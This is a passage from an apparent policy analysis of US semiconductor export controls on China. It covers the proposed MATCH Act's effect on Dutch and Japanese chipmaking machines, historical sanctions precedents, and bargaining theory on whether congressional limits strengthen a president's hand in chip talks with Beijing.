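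The next day, the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over Nexperia's main decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Dutch court papers later showed that in June, American officials had said Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

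China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. In the November truce between the US and China, China agreed to let the shipments resume and the US suspended the affiliates rule. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

The timing suggests that the Dutch relaxed their measure partly because the US had relaxed its own, though the return of chip supplies was probably the stronger reason. The Dutch had acted within a day of a US rule and then faced Chinese retaliation, and Washington soon traded the rule away. An ally with that experience may hesitate to adopt the next American control if it expects the president to trade that one away too.

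### Japan's own dispute with China

Relations between Japan and China have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* that China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list in June 2026. The measures restrict supplies of goods with military uses.

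In September China targeted Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that factories use to form thin films on chips. Importers must now pay deposits of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China says Japanese companies were selling the chemical at unfairly low prices, and the deposits are provisional until it finishes its investigation. Japan protested. The measure may also hurt Chinese chipmakers, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need.

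China imposed these deposits in the same month that it agreed to extend its truce with the US, so the truce did not protect Japan. The dispute makes it harder for a US president to include Japanese machines in a bargain with China. Japan would have little reason to approve more sales to China while China was punishing Japanese companies, unless the deal also brought them relief. Japan could seek that relief directly by offering China licences, but the US could block the shipments by ending Japan's exemption.

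## How would the MATCH Act bind the allies and the president?

BIS exempts the Netherlands and Japan from most of its licence requirements for foreign-made chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would require BIS to extend US controls to Dutch and Japanese machines if the two governments did not adopt matching controls by a deadline. The US would also have to keep its own controls on the machines tight, so a president would have less to offer China.

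Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. BIS had not substantively updated its controls on these machines since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the Senate bill, complained that US restrictions were stronger than close allies', which "puts American companies last" (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). Supporters also want to exploit China's dependence on foreign machines, which FDD Action (2026) calls the "most controllable choke point" in the country's AI supply chain.

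The Act may still be left out of the defence bill. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thinks it is too broad and may be delayed until 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December.

### The timetable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a rewritten version of the bill that Baumgartner offered in committee in April. The table shows what its deadlines would be if the president signed it on 18 December 2026, exactly a year after he signed the last defence bill.

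| Day | Date | What US officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 December 2026 | Start talks with allies that make key machines |
| 90 | 18 March 2027 | Identify the machines and Chinese factories that warrant controls |
| 120 | 17 April 2027 | Report to Congress on the talks and on any incentives the allies need |
| 180 | 16 June 2027 | Send the first yearly report and certifications |
| 240 | 15 August 2027 | Certify that every ally matches US controls, or list those that do not |
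| 300 | 14 October 2027 | Meet the day-240 deadline, if they have used the full extension |
| Five years | 18 December 2031 | None; the Act expires |

The other two published versions give the allies less time. They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which is Baumgartner's original bill, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

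| | Original House bill | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Machine sales to restricted factories | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required, with no set policy |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

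Negotiators have not published the compromise text. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, states that the version meant for the defence bill gives the allies 150 days. That matches the Senate bill, but the reported compromise on servicing is closer to the House substitute. The final text may combine provisions from both, or the 150-day figure may be out of date.

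The difference matters because allied governments are slow to write controls. In 2023, Japan took about six months to bring rules into force after the understanding in Washington, and the Netherlands took about seven. At that pace, 240 days is realistic, but 150 days without the extension is probably too short. The US may also be slow. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has lost experts who negotiated the earlier agreements and has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments.

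### How US rules would reach a Dutch machine

The House substitute would impose two kinds of restriction. The first would require a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send "key chokepoint" machines anywhere in China. These are machines that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The second would cover almost anything with American content going to a "key" factory, such as one where a Chinese company makes advanced chips. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, so allied chipmakers could keep supplying their own plants there, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

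The list of chokepoint machines includes immersion DUV machines. Chinese companies meet only about 1% of China's demand for lithography equipment, according to CSIS, so the definition of a chokepoint machine might also cover the simpler dry DUV machines that ASML can now sell without a Dutch licence.

If an ally missed the deadline, BIS could apply US controls to the ally's machines in several ways. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, because the bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content. It could end the exemption for that country, or restrict how the ally's toolmakers use essential American components, such as the light sources in ASML's machines. The head of BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

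### What a president could no longer do

In the yearly report, BIS and the State Department would have to certify that exports of the listed machines to China need a US or allied licence, and that officials review applications under a presumption of denial. A president therefore could not move the machines to case-by-case review, the change BIS made for the H200. BIS could still approve individual sales as exceptions, and the bill does not limit their number.

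The first certification is due on day 180, two months before the allies' deadline, so officials might have to vouch for Dutch rules that do not yet exist. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the original bill also set the certification for day 180 but required the allies to comply by day 150.

Once an ally had matched US controls, BIS could lift the US controls on the ally's machines. BIS would have to reimpose them within 60 days if officials later found that the ally had "materially weakened" its own rules. Under the House substitute, lenient licensing counts as weakening. But no clause sets a deadline for that finding, so a president who wanted the Dutch to approve some sales as part of a bargain could tell officials not to investigate those sales. The yearly certification would make that harder, because officials would still have to vouch for how the Dutch review applications.

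The MATCH Act's only waiver would let Commerce extend the allies' deadline once, with the agreement of State, Defense and Energy, after certifying that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to match US controls. A president could not use the waiver just because a deal with China was close.

The five-year term would bind the next president for almost three years. The Blackwell ban lasts only 18 months, so the US would be free to trade chips well before it was free to trade machines. BIS's regulations would stay in force after the Act expired, but a president could then loosen them without Congress. The Senate bill has no expiry date, so a president would need Congress to repeal it.

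The House and Senate texts also differ on what happens if officials do nothing. Under the House substitute, BIS must extend US controls unless officials certify that every ally has complied. Under the Senate bill, BIS must do so only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with a particular country and that further delay would materially undermine national security. A president could therefore keep the controls from taking effect by continuing the talks and having officials withhold that certification, though the officials would miss a statutory deadline. None of the three versions sets a date by which BIS must finish its rules on allied machines.

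### Does section 4 leave a way out?

Section 4 of the House substitute states that the Act does not direct officials "to enact unilateral controls" where an ally's controls "do not have the same practical effect". Read literally, this undoes the central part of the bill, because BIS has to extend its controls only when an ally has failed to match them, and section 4 would excuse it from acting alone in that same situation.

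A narrower reading fits the whole text better. The clause may be meant to protect American toolmakers from rules that bind them while foreign rivals keep selling. The bill elsewhere forbids using the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. On this reading, BIS would still have to control Dutch machines, because that puts both countries' companies under the same rules. Courts also usually avoid reading one clause in a way that makes another pointless, which favours the narrower reading.

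A court might never decide the matter, though. The substitute applies ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the executive branch would mostly interpret section 4 for itself. A president could rely on the literal reading to spare the Dutch, or could still act against them, because section 4 only limits what the Act requires and does not forbid anything.

The Senate bill's equivalent clause is less useful to a president who wants to relax controls. It preserves Commerce's existing authority to control exports under ECRA, which most naturally means that BIS may impose controls beyond those the Act requires.

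### What the sponsors cut

Baumgartner's original bill alarmed the industry in the US and abroad, Freifeld reported for Reuters in April. It would have imposed a policy of denial on servicing as well as sales. It named Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and extended the restrictions to a very wide range of companies linked to those listed. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that a subsidiary created next year would have been covered automatically, whereas BIS now has to assess each one.

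Two weeks later Baumgartner had a much narrower draft. It dropped the two names and most of the wider group, but still covered factories that the US already restricts at CXMT, YMTC and the processor maker SMIC. It also removed the countrywide controls on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. Foreign companies would still need a US licence to service machines in the covered factories, but BIS would no longer have to refuse it.

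Freifeld does not name any company that asked for these changes, but the cuts suggest that commercial objections carried more weight than diplomatic ones. Lam and Tokyo Electron kept a product they could sell, and ASML gained a chance of keeping its service business. The Dutch government objected mainly to the reach of US law into other countries, and that part of the bill survived.

The change on servicing would also give a US president something new to trade. At present a president has little to offer China on ASML's maintenance work, because the Dutch government has most of the legal power over it. If the US extended its controls to Dutch machines, it could grant or withhold licences for that work, though ASML might still need Dutch permission.

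### The Dutch objection

In May 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that it opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect, which would apply US controls to exports from other countries. It had raised this objection with members of Congress and the administration. Members of parliament also asked whether a servicing ban could lead to breach-of-contract claims against ASML, and the government largely referred them to its earlier answers.

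Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, took the complaint to Washington in June, where he met Lutnick and members of Congress. Van Gerven reported that Sjoerdsma agreed sensitive technology should not reach military users but objected to "cooperation by force". The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on the same trip, after waiting for the EU to get on board. Membership offers little protection here, because none of the April texts exempts the group's members.

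Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the Act. He and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had promised to do "everything in their power" against it, according to IO+. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also insisted that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. 葉 cites a senior European official who said the White House had answered such complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. That answer suits the White House, but it also fits the administration's opposition to the bill.

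### What the toolmakers and Japan stand to lose

ASML's shares fell after the original bill appeared, Manufacturing Dive noted. The company declined to comment on the revised version in April. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk if it could neither sell nor service machines in China. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of forecast revenue in 2028, according to 葉. ASML could survive either loss, but Chinese customers might not come back if they had found other suppliers.

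American toolmakers have mixed interests in the bill. It aims to subject rivals such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to the same tougher curbs that American firms face, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), and the American firms would gain from that. But the original bill would also have imposed new limits on their own products, which they did not want.

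The Japanese government's position is less clear. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales, and China is already punishing Japanese companies over Taiwan, so the government has reason to avoid another dispute. It also has reason to stay close to Washington while that pressure lasts. The cut to the etching rules removed one of the clearest grievances Japanese companies had.

Japan and the Netherlands both added national controls in 2023, so CSIS goes too far in arguing that neither can control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. Full compliance with the MATCH Act would still be difficult. CSIS argues that both countries would need demanding legislative work, and the Dutch rules list types of machine, while the Act would also require licences for unlisted goods going to particular Chinese factories.

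CSIS also warns that American data centres and electronics makers could pay more for memory if CXMT and YMTC, which depend heavily on ASML's machines, produced less. Memory prices rose by roughly 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Beijing's response

In April a Chinese embassy spokesman accused the US of trying to "coerce other countries into joining its technological blockade", Freifeld reported. When the three chip bills entered the Senate defence package in July, another spokesman urged Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow.

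China also has ways to retaliate. In April it issued supply-chain security regulations that bring its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one framework. The Netherlands learned from the Nexperia dispute how quickly a Chinese export block can hurt European manufacturers. It might suffer more than the US if Beijing punished whichever government refused the licence.

China is already working to make its own chipmaking machines. Since December 2025 it has required chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, with temporary waivers for foreign-owned plants. Critics of the Act argue that it would push China to make its own machines. It could speed up the existing effort, though Chinese companies would have to build replacements without the foreign machines and service they now rely on.

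### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

European governments have defied this kind of US pressure before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to their own countries. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American designs under licence, such as makers of General Electric turbines.

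Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all rejected the extension. France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid companies to comply with the US ban. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The US retaliated by denying American oil and gas technology to companies that shipped equipment.

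Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. He cited a new understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied being party to any agreement. Soviet gas was flowing through the new pipeline to France by 1984.

The US has more leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline's suppliers. Those European companies already had some American turbine parts and could make others themselves. A Dutch court could order ASML to deliver a machine, but it could not supply the American light source the machine needs. The Dutch also accept part of the American aim, since they already block exports of EUV machines to China, while European governments in 1982 wanted the pipeline's gas.

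European companies may also comply even when their governments tell them not to. A 1996 EU law forbids companies to obey certain US sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. When the US restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business.

Reagan could end the dispute because he had imposed the sanctions himself. Under the MATCH Act, a president who faced similar resistance would have to find a way around the statute or ask Congress to change it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* presents this as an advantage, because a legal duty to escalate is "a credible commitment" that should push allies to act. But if the allies refused anyway, the president would have to continue a damaging dispute.

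### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

American pressure worked better on Japan and Norway. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, sent a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the group through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc.

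The scandal became public in 1987, and the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. That September Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading arm. Congress passed much weaker sanctions in August 1988 after heavy lobbying. Only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company faced a three-year import ban, while the parent companies lost US government contracts, with exceptions.

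The threat of US sanctions over Toshiba Machine was enough to make Japan tighten its law almost a year before the sanctions passed. But the US was asking Japan for something easier than it would ask of the Dutch under the MATCH Act. Toshiba Machine had lied to Japanese officials to evade a rule that Japan itself supported. ASML sells immersion machines to China with Dutch licences, so the Dutch government would have to change its policy, not just enforce it.

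The closest precedent is the Dutch decision in 2024 to put two older ASML models on their own control list after the US had restricted them. The MATCH Act offers a similar exchange, in which an ally that adopts matching controls can have the American ones lifted. If the Act passed, the Dutch would probably protest and then accept that exchange, which would let them keep making the licensing decisions themselves. But if the US later found that they had granted too many licences, the American controls would return within 60 days.

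## Can limits on a president strengthen US bargaining?

Supporters of the MATCH Act expect allies to take American pressure more seriously if the law obliges US officials to escalate. Their argument comes from bargaining theory, in which a negotiator can sometimes gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Applied to chips and China, it contains three separate claims:

- A limit on the president makes a refusal believable, so Beijing accepts that it cannot have Blackwell chips.
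- A limit makes a threat believable, so Beijing expects tighter controls if it withholds rare earths.
- A limit makes a promise believable, so Beijing expects the US to relax a control and leave it relaxed.

A ban on chip sales directly supports a refusal. It adds little to a threat, and it can make a promise less believable.

### Gaining by being unable to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had already seen it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

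One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he has little reason to believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

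American officials can gain the same advantage from a statute. If they are free to make the best deal they can, the other side may hold out, expecting them to give in. But holding out is pointless if the law fixes their position and Congress clearly won't change it in time. An 18-month Blackwell ban would meet those conditions fairly well, since repeal would normally need 60 Senate votes. A 30-day review of H200 licences would not, because Beijing would know that the president could probably still approve them.

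A limit can also protect a negotiator from blackmail. Schelling imagines tariff talks about cheese and cars in which one side threatens to raise an unrelated tariff. If the other side's negotiators have no authority to discuss that tariff, the first side has to save the threat for another occasion. With a Blackwell ban in force, the president could not have agreed on his own to let China have Blackwell chips in return for relief from its October 2025 rare-earth controls. China would probably have asked for something else, such as the suspension of the affiliates rule, which it did obtain.

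The protection is incomplete. Just as the seller in Schelling's example could pay the third person to cancel the bet, Beijing could welcome Nvidia's chips again to give the company a reason to lobby for repeal. If China also binds itself to a firm position, there may be no deal that both countries can accept.

### How Congress narrows the range of deals

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and each also needs consent at home, whether from a legislature, a ministry or an interest group. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win this consent a country's win-set. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

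Suppose China would make a certain concession for at least 20,000 H200-class chips, and the president would sell up to 100,000. If they split the difference, China gets 60,000. If Congress would accept a sale of at most 50,000, splitting the difference gives China 35,000, so the US gets the same concession for 25,000 fewer chips. If Congress would accept only 10,000, there is no deal, because China requires at least 20,000.

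This example follows a simple model in Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*. The model assumes that each side knows the other's limits and that needing approval at home does not itself make talks more likely to fail. In the model, Congress affects the outcome only if it is stricter than the president. The Blackwell ban matches the president's current policy, so its bargaining value would come from convincing Beijing that the policy won't soften.

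Theorists disagree about how often such limits help. Clark and colleagues cite a model by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff in which the advantage appears only under narrow conditions. The advantage appears more readily in an earlier model by Clark and Duchesne, which makes a different assumption about what each side knows.

Some real cases fit the theory. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The Senate approved the two resulting treaties in 1978 with 68 votes each, only one more than required. Clark and colleagues attribute the European Union's frequent success in trade talks with the US partly to the unusual rules that bind its negotiators.

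A country's win-set can grow under pressure, because people at home will accept more when going without a deal hurts them. Few Americans would suffer if China received no Blackwell chips, but many carmakers would if they couldn't get rare earths. Informal opposition in Congress might therefore weaken just when China was pressing hardest. A statute would be more reliable, because opponents of a concession could block repeal even if many members had changed their minds.

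### Threats to tighten controls

A president can already tighten chip controls overnight, but Beijing doubts whether he would risk losing rare earths again by doing so. A law could reduce that doubt by ordering BIS to impose a particular control if China broke a particular term of a deal. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because once a threat has failed, both sides want an excuse for it not to be carried out.

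None of the three chip bills sets a conditional penalty for China. The Blackwell ban would apply however Beijing behaved, and the MATCH Act's conditional penalty is for allies. The suspended affiliates rule comes closer because it returns by default, but BIS has already postponed its return once.

A president could also warn Beijing that Congress will impose something worse if Beijing rejects his terms. That warning works only if China expects Congress to hold back after a deal. Schelling describes a game in which a player must commit to both a threat and a promise, because the other player has no reason to comply if punishment follows either way.

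### Why promises are different

Schelling uses a company's legal right to be sued to explain what makes a promise credible. No company wants to be sued, but few people would lend to one that could ignore its debts. A ban on selling chips gives China no equivalent protection if the US breaks a promise.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which its leader fails to win consent at home. Congressional review of chip licences would add a risk of involuntary defection without removing the risk of voluntary defection, because BIS could still revoke a licence a month after it passed review.

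The same law can therefore strengthen a president's refusal and weaken a president's promise. A president can make a refusal believable just by showing that someone with a veto will say no, but a promise lasts only if everyone who could undo it, including future presidents, leaves it in place.

Putnam also expects a government that is unsure whether the other side will ratify a deal to demand a more generous offer. To get one, it may even pretend to be unsure.

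### A model of China's choice

Suppose China must pay a cost of 4 now, perhaps by lifting a mineral restriction, in return for chip relief worth 10. It gets the 10 only if the US delivers the relief and keeps it in place. If *p* is the chance that the US does both, China's expected gain is

10*p* − 4.

China accepts only if *p* is above 40%. The table breaks *p* into the chance of delivery and the chance that delivered relief lasts. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

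| | Delivered | Kept, if delivered | Both (*p*) | China's expected gain | Relief China would need for a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President acting alone | 90% | 40% | 36% | −0.4 | 11.1 |
| Review with possible disapproval | 80% | 40% | 32% | −0.8 | 12.5 |
| Deal that Congress has approved | 95% | 80% | 76% | +3.6 | 5.3 |

In the second row, review makes delivery a little less likely and does not make the relief last longer, so China rejects the offer or asks for about 13% more relief than it would need from a president acting alone. In the third row, the law requires the relief to continue, so a later president could not simply cancel it. A law that only permitted chip sales would add much less, since BIS could still refuse the licences.

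The third row assumes that Congress votes before China delivers its side of the deal. If China had to deliver first, with a 50% chance of approval, *p* would fall to 38% and China would reject the deal. It would need at least a 53% chance of approval to accept.

The model so far treats withdrawn relief as worthless. That suits a promise of long-term access to chips, but China keeps any chips that have already arrived. Suppose relief that the US delivers and later withdraws is still worth 5. With the president acting alone, its expected value becomes

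0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) = 6.3,

which is well above the cost of 4. A president with no backing from Congress can therefore make a believable offer of chips now, even if Beijing doubts an offer of access for the next decade.

The two countries could also divide the deal into smaller exchanges, as Schelling recommends when neither side trusts the other. Suppose there is a 36% chance that the US will honour the whole deal and a 64% chance that it will break it from the start. If China pays in four instalments of 1 and stops after the first failure, its expected gain is

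0.36 × 6 − 0.64 × 1 = 1.52.

Making all its concessions at once would give China −0.4. China would agree to make them in stages if it put the chance of an honest deal above about 14%. Staging doesn't work for a concession that China cannot divide, such as disclosing a secret.

### When a legislature makes promises more credible

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures often make a democracy's promises more credible. According to a review by Alm and Burkhart, she looked mainly at how governments carry out agreements, because a bargain is worth little if a leader can't enforce it at home. She expected both credibility and cooperation to increase when legislators participate in a regular, organised way.

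Her study of American food aid found that attempts to use it in ways that required long-term commitments failed without support from Congress. She also found that European countries whose parliaments got involved early, such as Denmark, were better at implementing agreements. Alm and Burkhart praise the historical work but note that she relied heavily on other researchers' data.

Food aid needs money from Congress every year, but BIS can license chips without any. Congress could therefore do more to make chip relief last than to help deliver it. Martin's evidence also concerns legislatures that take part in making or carrying out an agreement. The published chip bills mostly give members of Congress notice and time to object, which does not commit them to defending a deal.

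Asking Congress to approve a deal can itself reassure the other side. Martin (2003) argues in *The President and International Commitments* that presidents use treaties to signal that they intend to comply, since a treaty takes far more time and effort than an executive agreement. By the same reasoning, Beijing might have reason to doubt a president who could ask Congress to approve a chip deal but chose not to.

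Congress has made trade agreements easier to approve. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duties on them, but Congress did not ratify the change. According to Putnam, the Trade Act of 1974 then guaranteed a vote without amendments on future deals, partly to reassure trading partners. None of the published chip bills offers a similar procedure for approving a bargain with China.

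Other governments do sometimes believe a president who acts alone. At the Bonn summit in 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free US oil prices by the end of 1980, although his energy programme was stuck in Congress. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before he used his administrative powers to begin lifting price controls. Before the summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, to Bonn to help explain what was politically possible. But influential officials in Germany and Japan already wanted the policies Carter was requesting, so their governments gave up less than it seemed. China would lose much more if it made a major concession and the chips never came.

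### Do leaders tie their own hands?

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (UC Press, 1993) tested Putnam's ideas in case studies of eleven sets of negotiations. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans, one of the editors, found that leaders rarely tied their hands on purpose and that the tactic seldom worked when they tried. Because leaders rarely seek such limits, any bargaining advantage from them is harder to detect.

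In *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, Moravcsik (1994) argues that leaders usually care more about their freedom at home than about the extra bargaining power that domestic limits can give them. They therefore use foreign negotiations to loosen those limits, which he calls "cutting slack". For example, a president can present Congress with a finished deal and warn that rejecting it would damage the country's reputation.

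Reiter (2025) makes a similar argument about war in *Untied Hands*. He thinks states prefer to keep the option of backing down from a threat, even though giving it up might make the threat more convincing. Being unable to back down is less dangerous in a chip dispute than in a military crisis, so governments may be more willing to give up that option in trade. The White House's opposition to the chip bills still fits the pattern both scholars describe.

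A limit may still be useful once Congress has imposed it. A president who fought the Blackwell ban could cite it in Beijing, and his opposition might make the excuse more convincing.

### Do targets believe promises of relief?

Research on coercion has focused more on threats than on what happens after the target complies. In work published in 2024, political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which steps that make punishment look certain can also make it look unavoidable, leaving the target nothing to gain by complying. The US is exposed to this problem because Congress, the executive and individual states can all impose sanctions, and lifting them may require several bodies to agree.

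Congress can make it harder for a president to keep a promise to another country, as it did after a 1994 deal with North Korea. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme, and the US offered fuel oil and help with two nuclear reactors. Within weeks, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress. Congress was slow to fund the oil, and shipments often arrived late. North Korea was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, so late American deliveries were only one cause of the deal's collapse in 2002.

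Relief can also disappoint even when a government delivers it as promised. After the US lifted many sanctions on Iran in January 2016, large European banks mostly stayed away because they still had to comply with the remaining American sanctions and feared that others would return. A Chinese company might respond to looser chip controls with similar caution, buying Nvidia chips for immediate use but still designing its software for Huawei's in case a new American rule cut off supplies.

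### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal is a useful test of congressional review because Congress created the review during the negotiations. In an open letter organised by Tom Cotton and published on 9 March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen" and that a future Congress could change its terms. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda.

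Congress then passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. President Obama signed it in May. The law gave Congress 30 days to review a deal, or 60 in summer, and barred the president from waiving statutory sanctions during the review.

Negotiators finished the deal on 14 July. In September a motion to end Senate debate on a resolution of disapproval won 58 votes to 42, two short of the 60 required, so Obama never had to veto the resolution. The House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 to 162. The deal went ahead even though majorities in both chambers opposed it.

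Iran accepted the agreement despite public warnings that it might not last, partly because it would keep some of the benefits if the US withdrew. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would be able to use about $50 billion of its own money held abroad. Iran could also reverse some of its concessions. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia but put thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage. In the model's terms, Iran lost less by making concessions and could keep some of the relief even if the deal failed.

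President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 without needing a vote in Congress. The main sanctions laws let presidents waive penalties for at most several months at a time, so sanctions could return once he stopped renewing the waivers. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enriched uranium in 2019. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. American negotiators said they could not give one, and the talks failed.

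The case supports the model's low figure for relief that has merely survived a review. Senators who defeated the disapproval resolution in 2015 showed that opponents lacked the votes to block the deal, but they did not oblige the next president to keep it.

A treaty might not have done so either. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, 30 years after the Senate approved it. A statute repealing the sanctions would have been stronger, but presidents could have imposed new ones under emergency powers. A chip deal would face the same problem, because BIS could restore a control under ECRA unless Congress suspended that power for the length of the deal. Congress can also be very slow to lift a restriction after the other country has complied, as it was with Jackson–Vanik.

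### Chinese views of American promises

Chinese officials have mostly complained about new measures from the executive branch. On 12 May 2025, the US and China agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days. The next day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, and the controls on chip-design software followed later that month. On 2 June China's commerce ministry said that these measures and the cancellation of Chinese students' visas had seriously undermined the Geneva agreement. American officials accused China of breaking the agreement first by delaying rare-earth exports.

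The ministry made a similar complaint in October 2025. It said the US had introduced a series of new restrictions, including the affiliates rule, in little more than 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. These complaints also served to justify China's own controls, but the US did add restrictions after the talks. A ban on Blackwell sales would not have prevented this, because the US was tightening controls, not relaxing them.

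China has a much older grievance over Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. But the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress had passed three years earlier, provides for the US to supply Taiwan with defensive arms, and sales have continued since. Chinese officials regularly cite the communiqué when they protest new sales, and they reject the idea that a domestic American law can override it. They could reasonably conclude from this that a president's promise is weak when it conflicts with an act of Congress.

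The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University, treats a state's strategic credibility as a foundation of its international leadership, and has argued that Trump's withdrawals from international agreements damaged US credibility. His argument is about reputation across many issues, so it doesn't show how Beijing would judge a particular chip shipment.

American officials have also given Beijing reason to distrust the purpose of chip sales. In July 2025 Lutnick said the US wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged purchases of the H20. An offer of chips is worth less to a government that suspects the seller plans to exploit its dependence.

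China suspends its own measures only for short periods, which is consistent with these doubts. Beijing may still exaggerate its distrust to get better terms, as Putnam would expect. But the three chip bills would do little about its main complaint, because they limit a president's power to relax controls while leaving him free to withdraw a concession and add new restrictions.

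## What could a president still offer China in AI talks?

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They created a forum for discussing AI risk and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government announced a chip concession in return for a commitment on AI.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China agreed to buy American farm goods and Boeing jets, and the two governments set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Advanced chips are sensitive, so the board was not designed to bargain over them. The leaders also discussed limits on AI but signed no agreement on them, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

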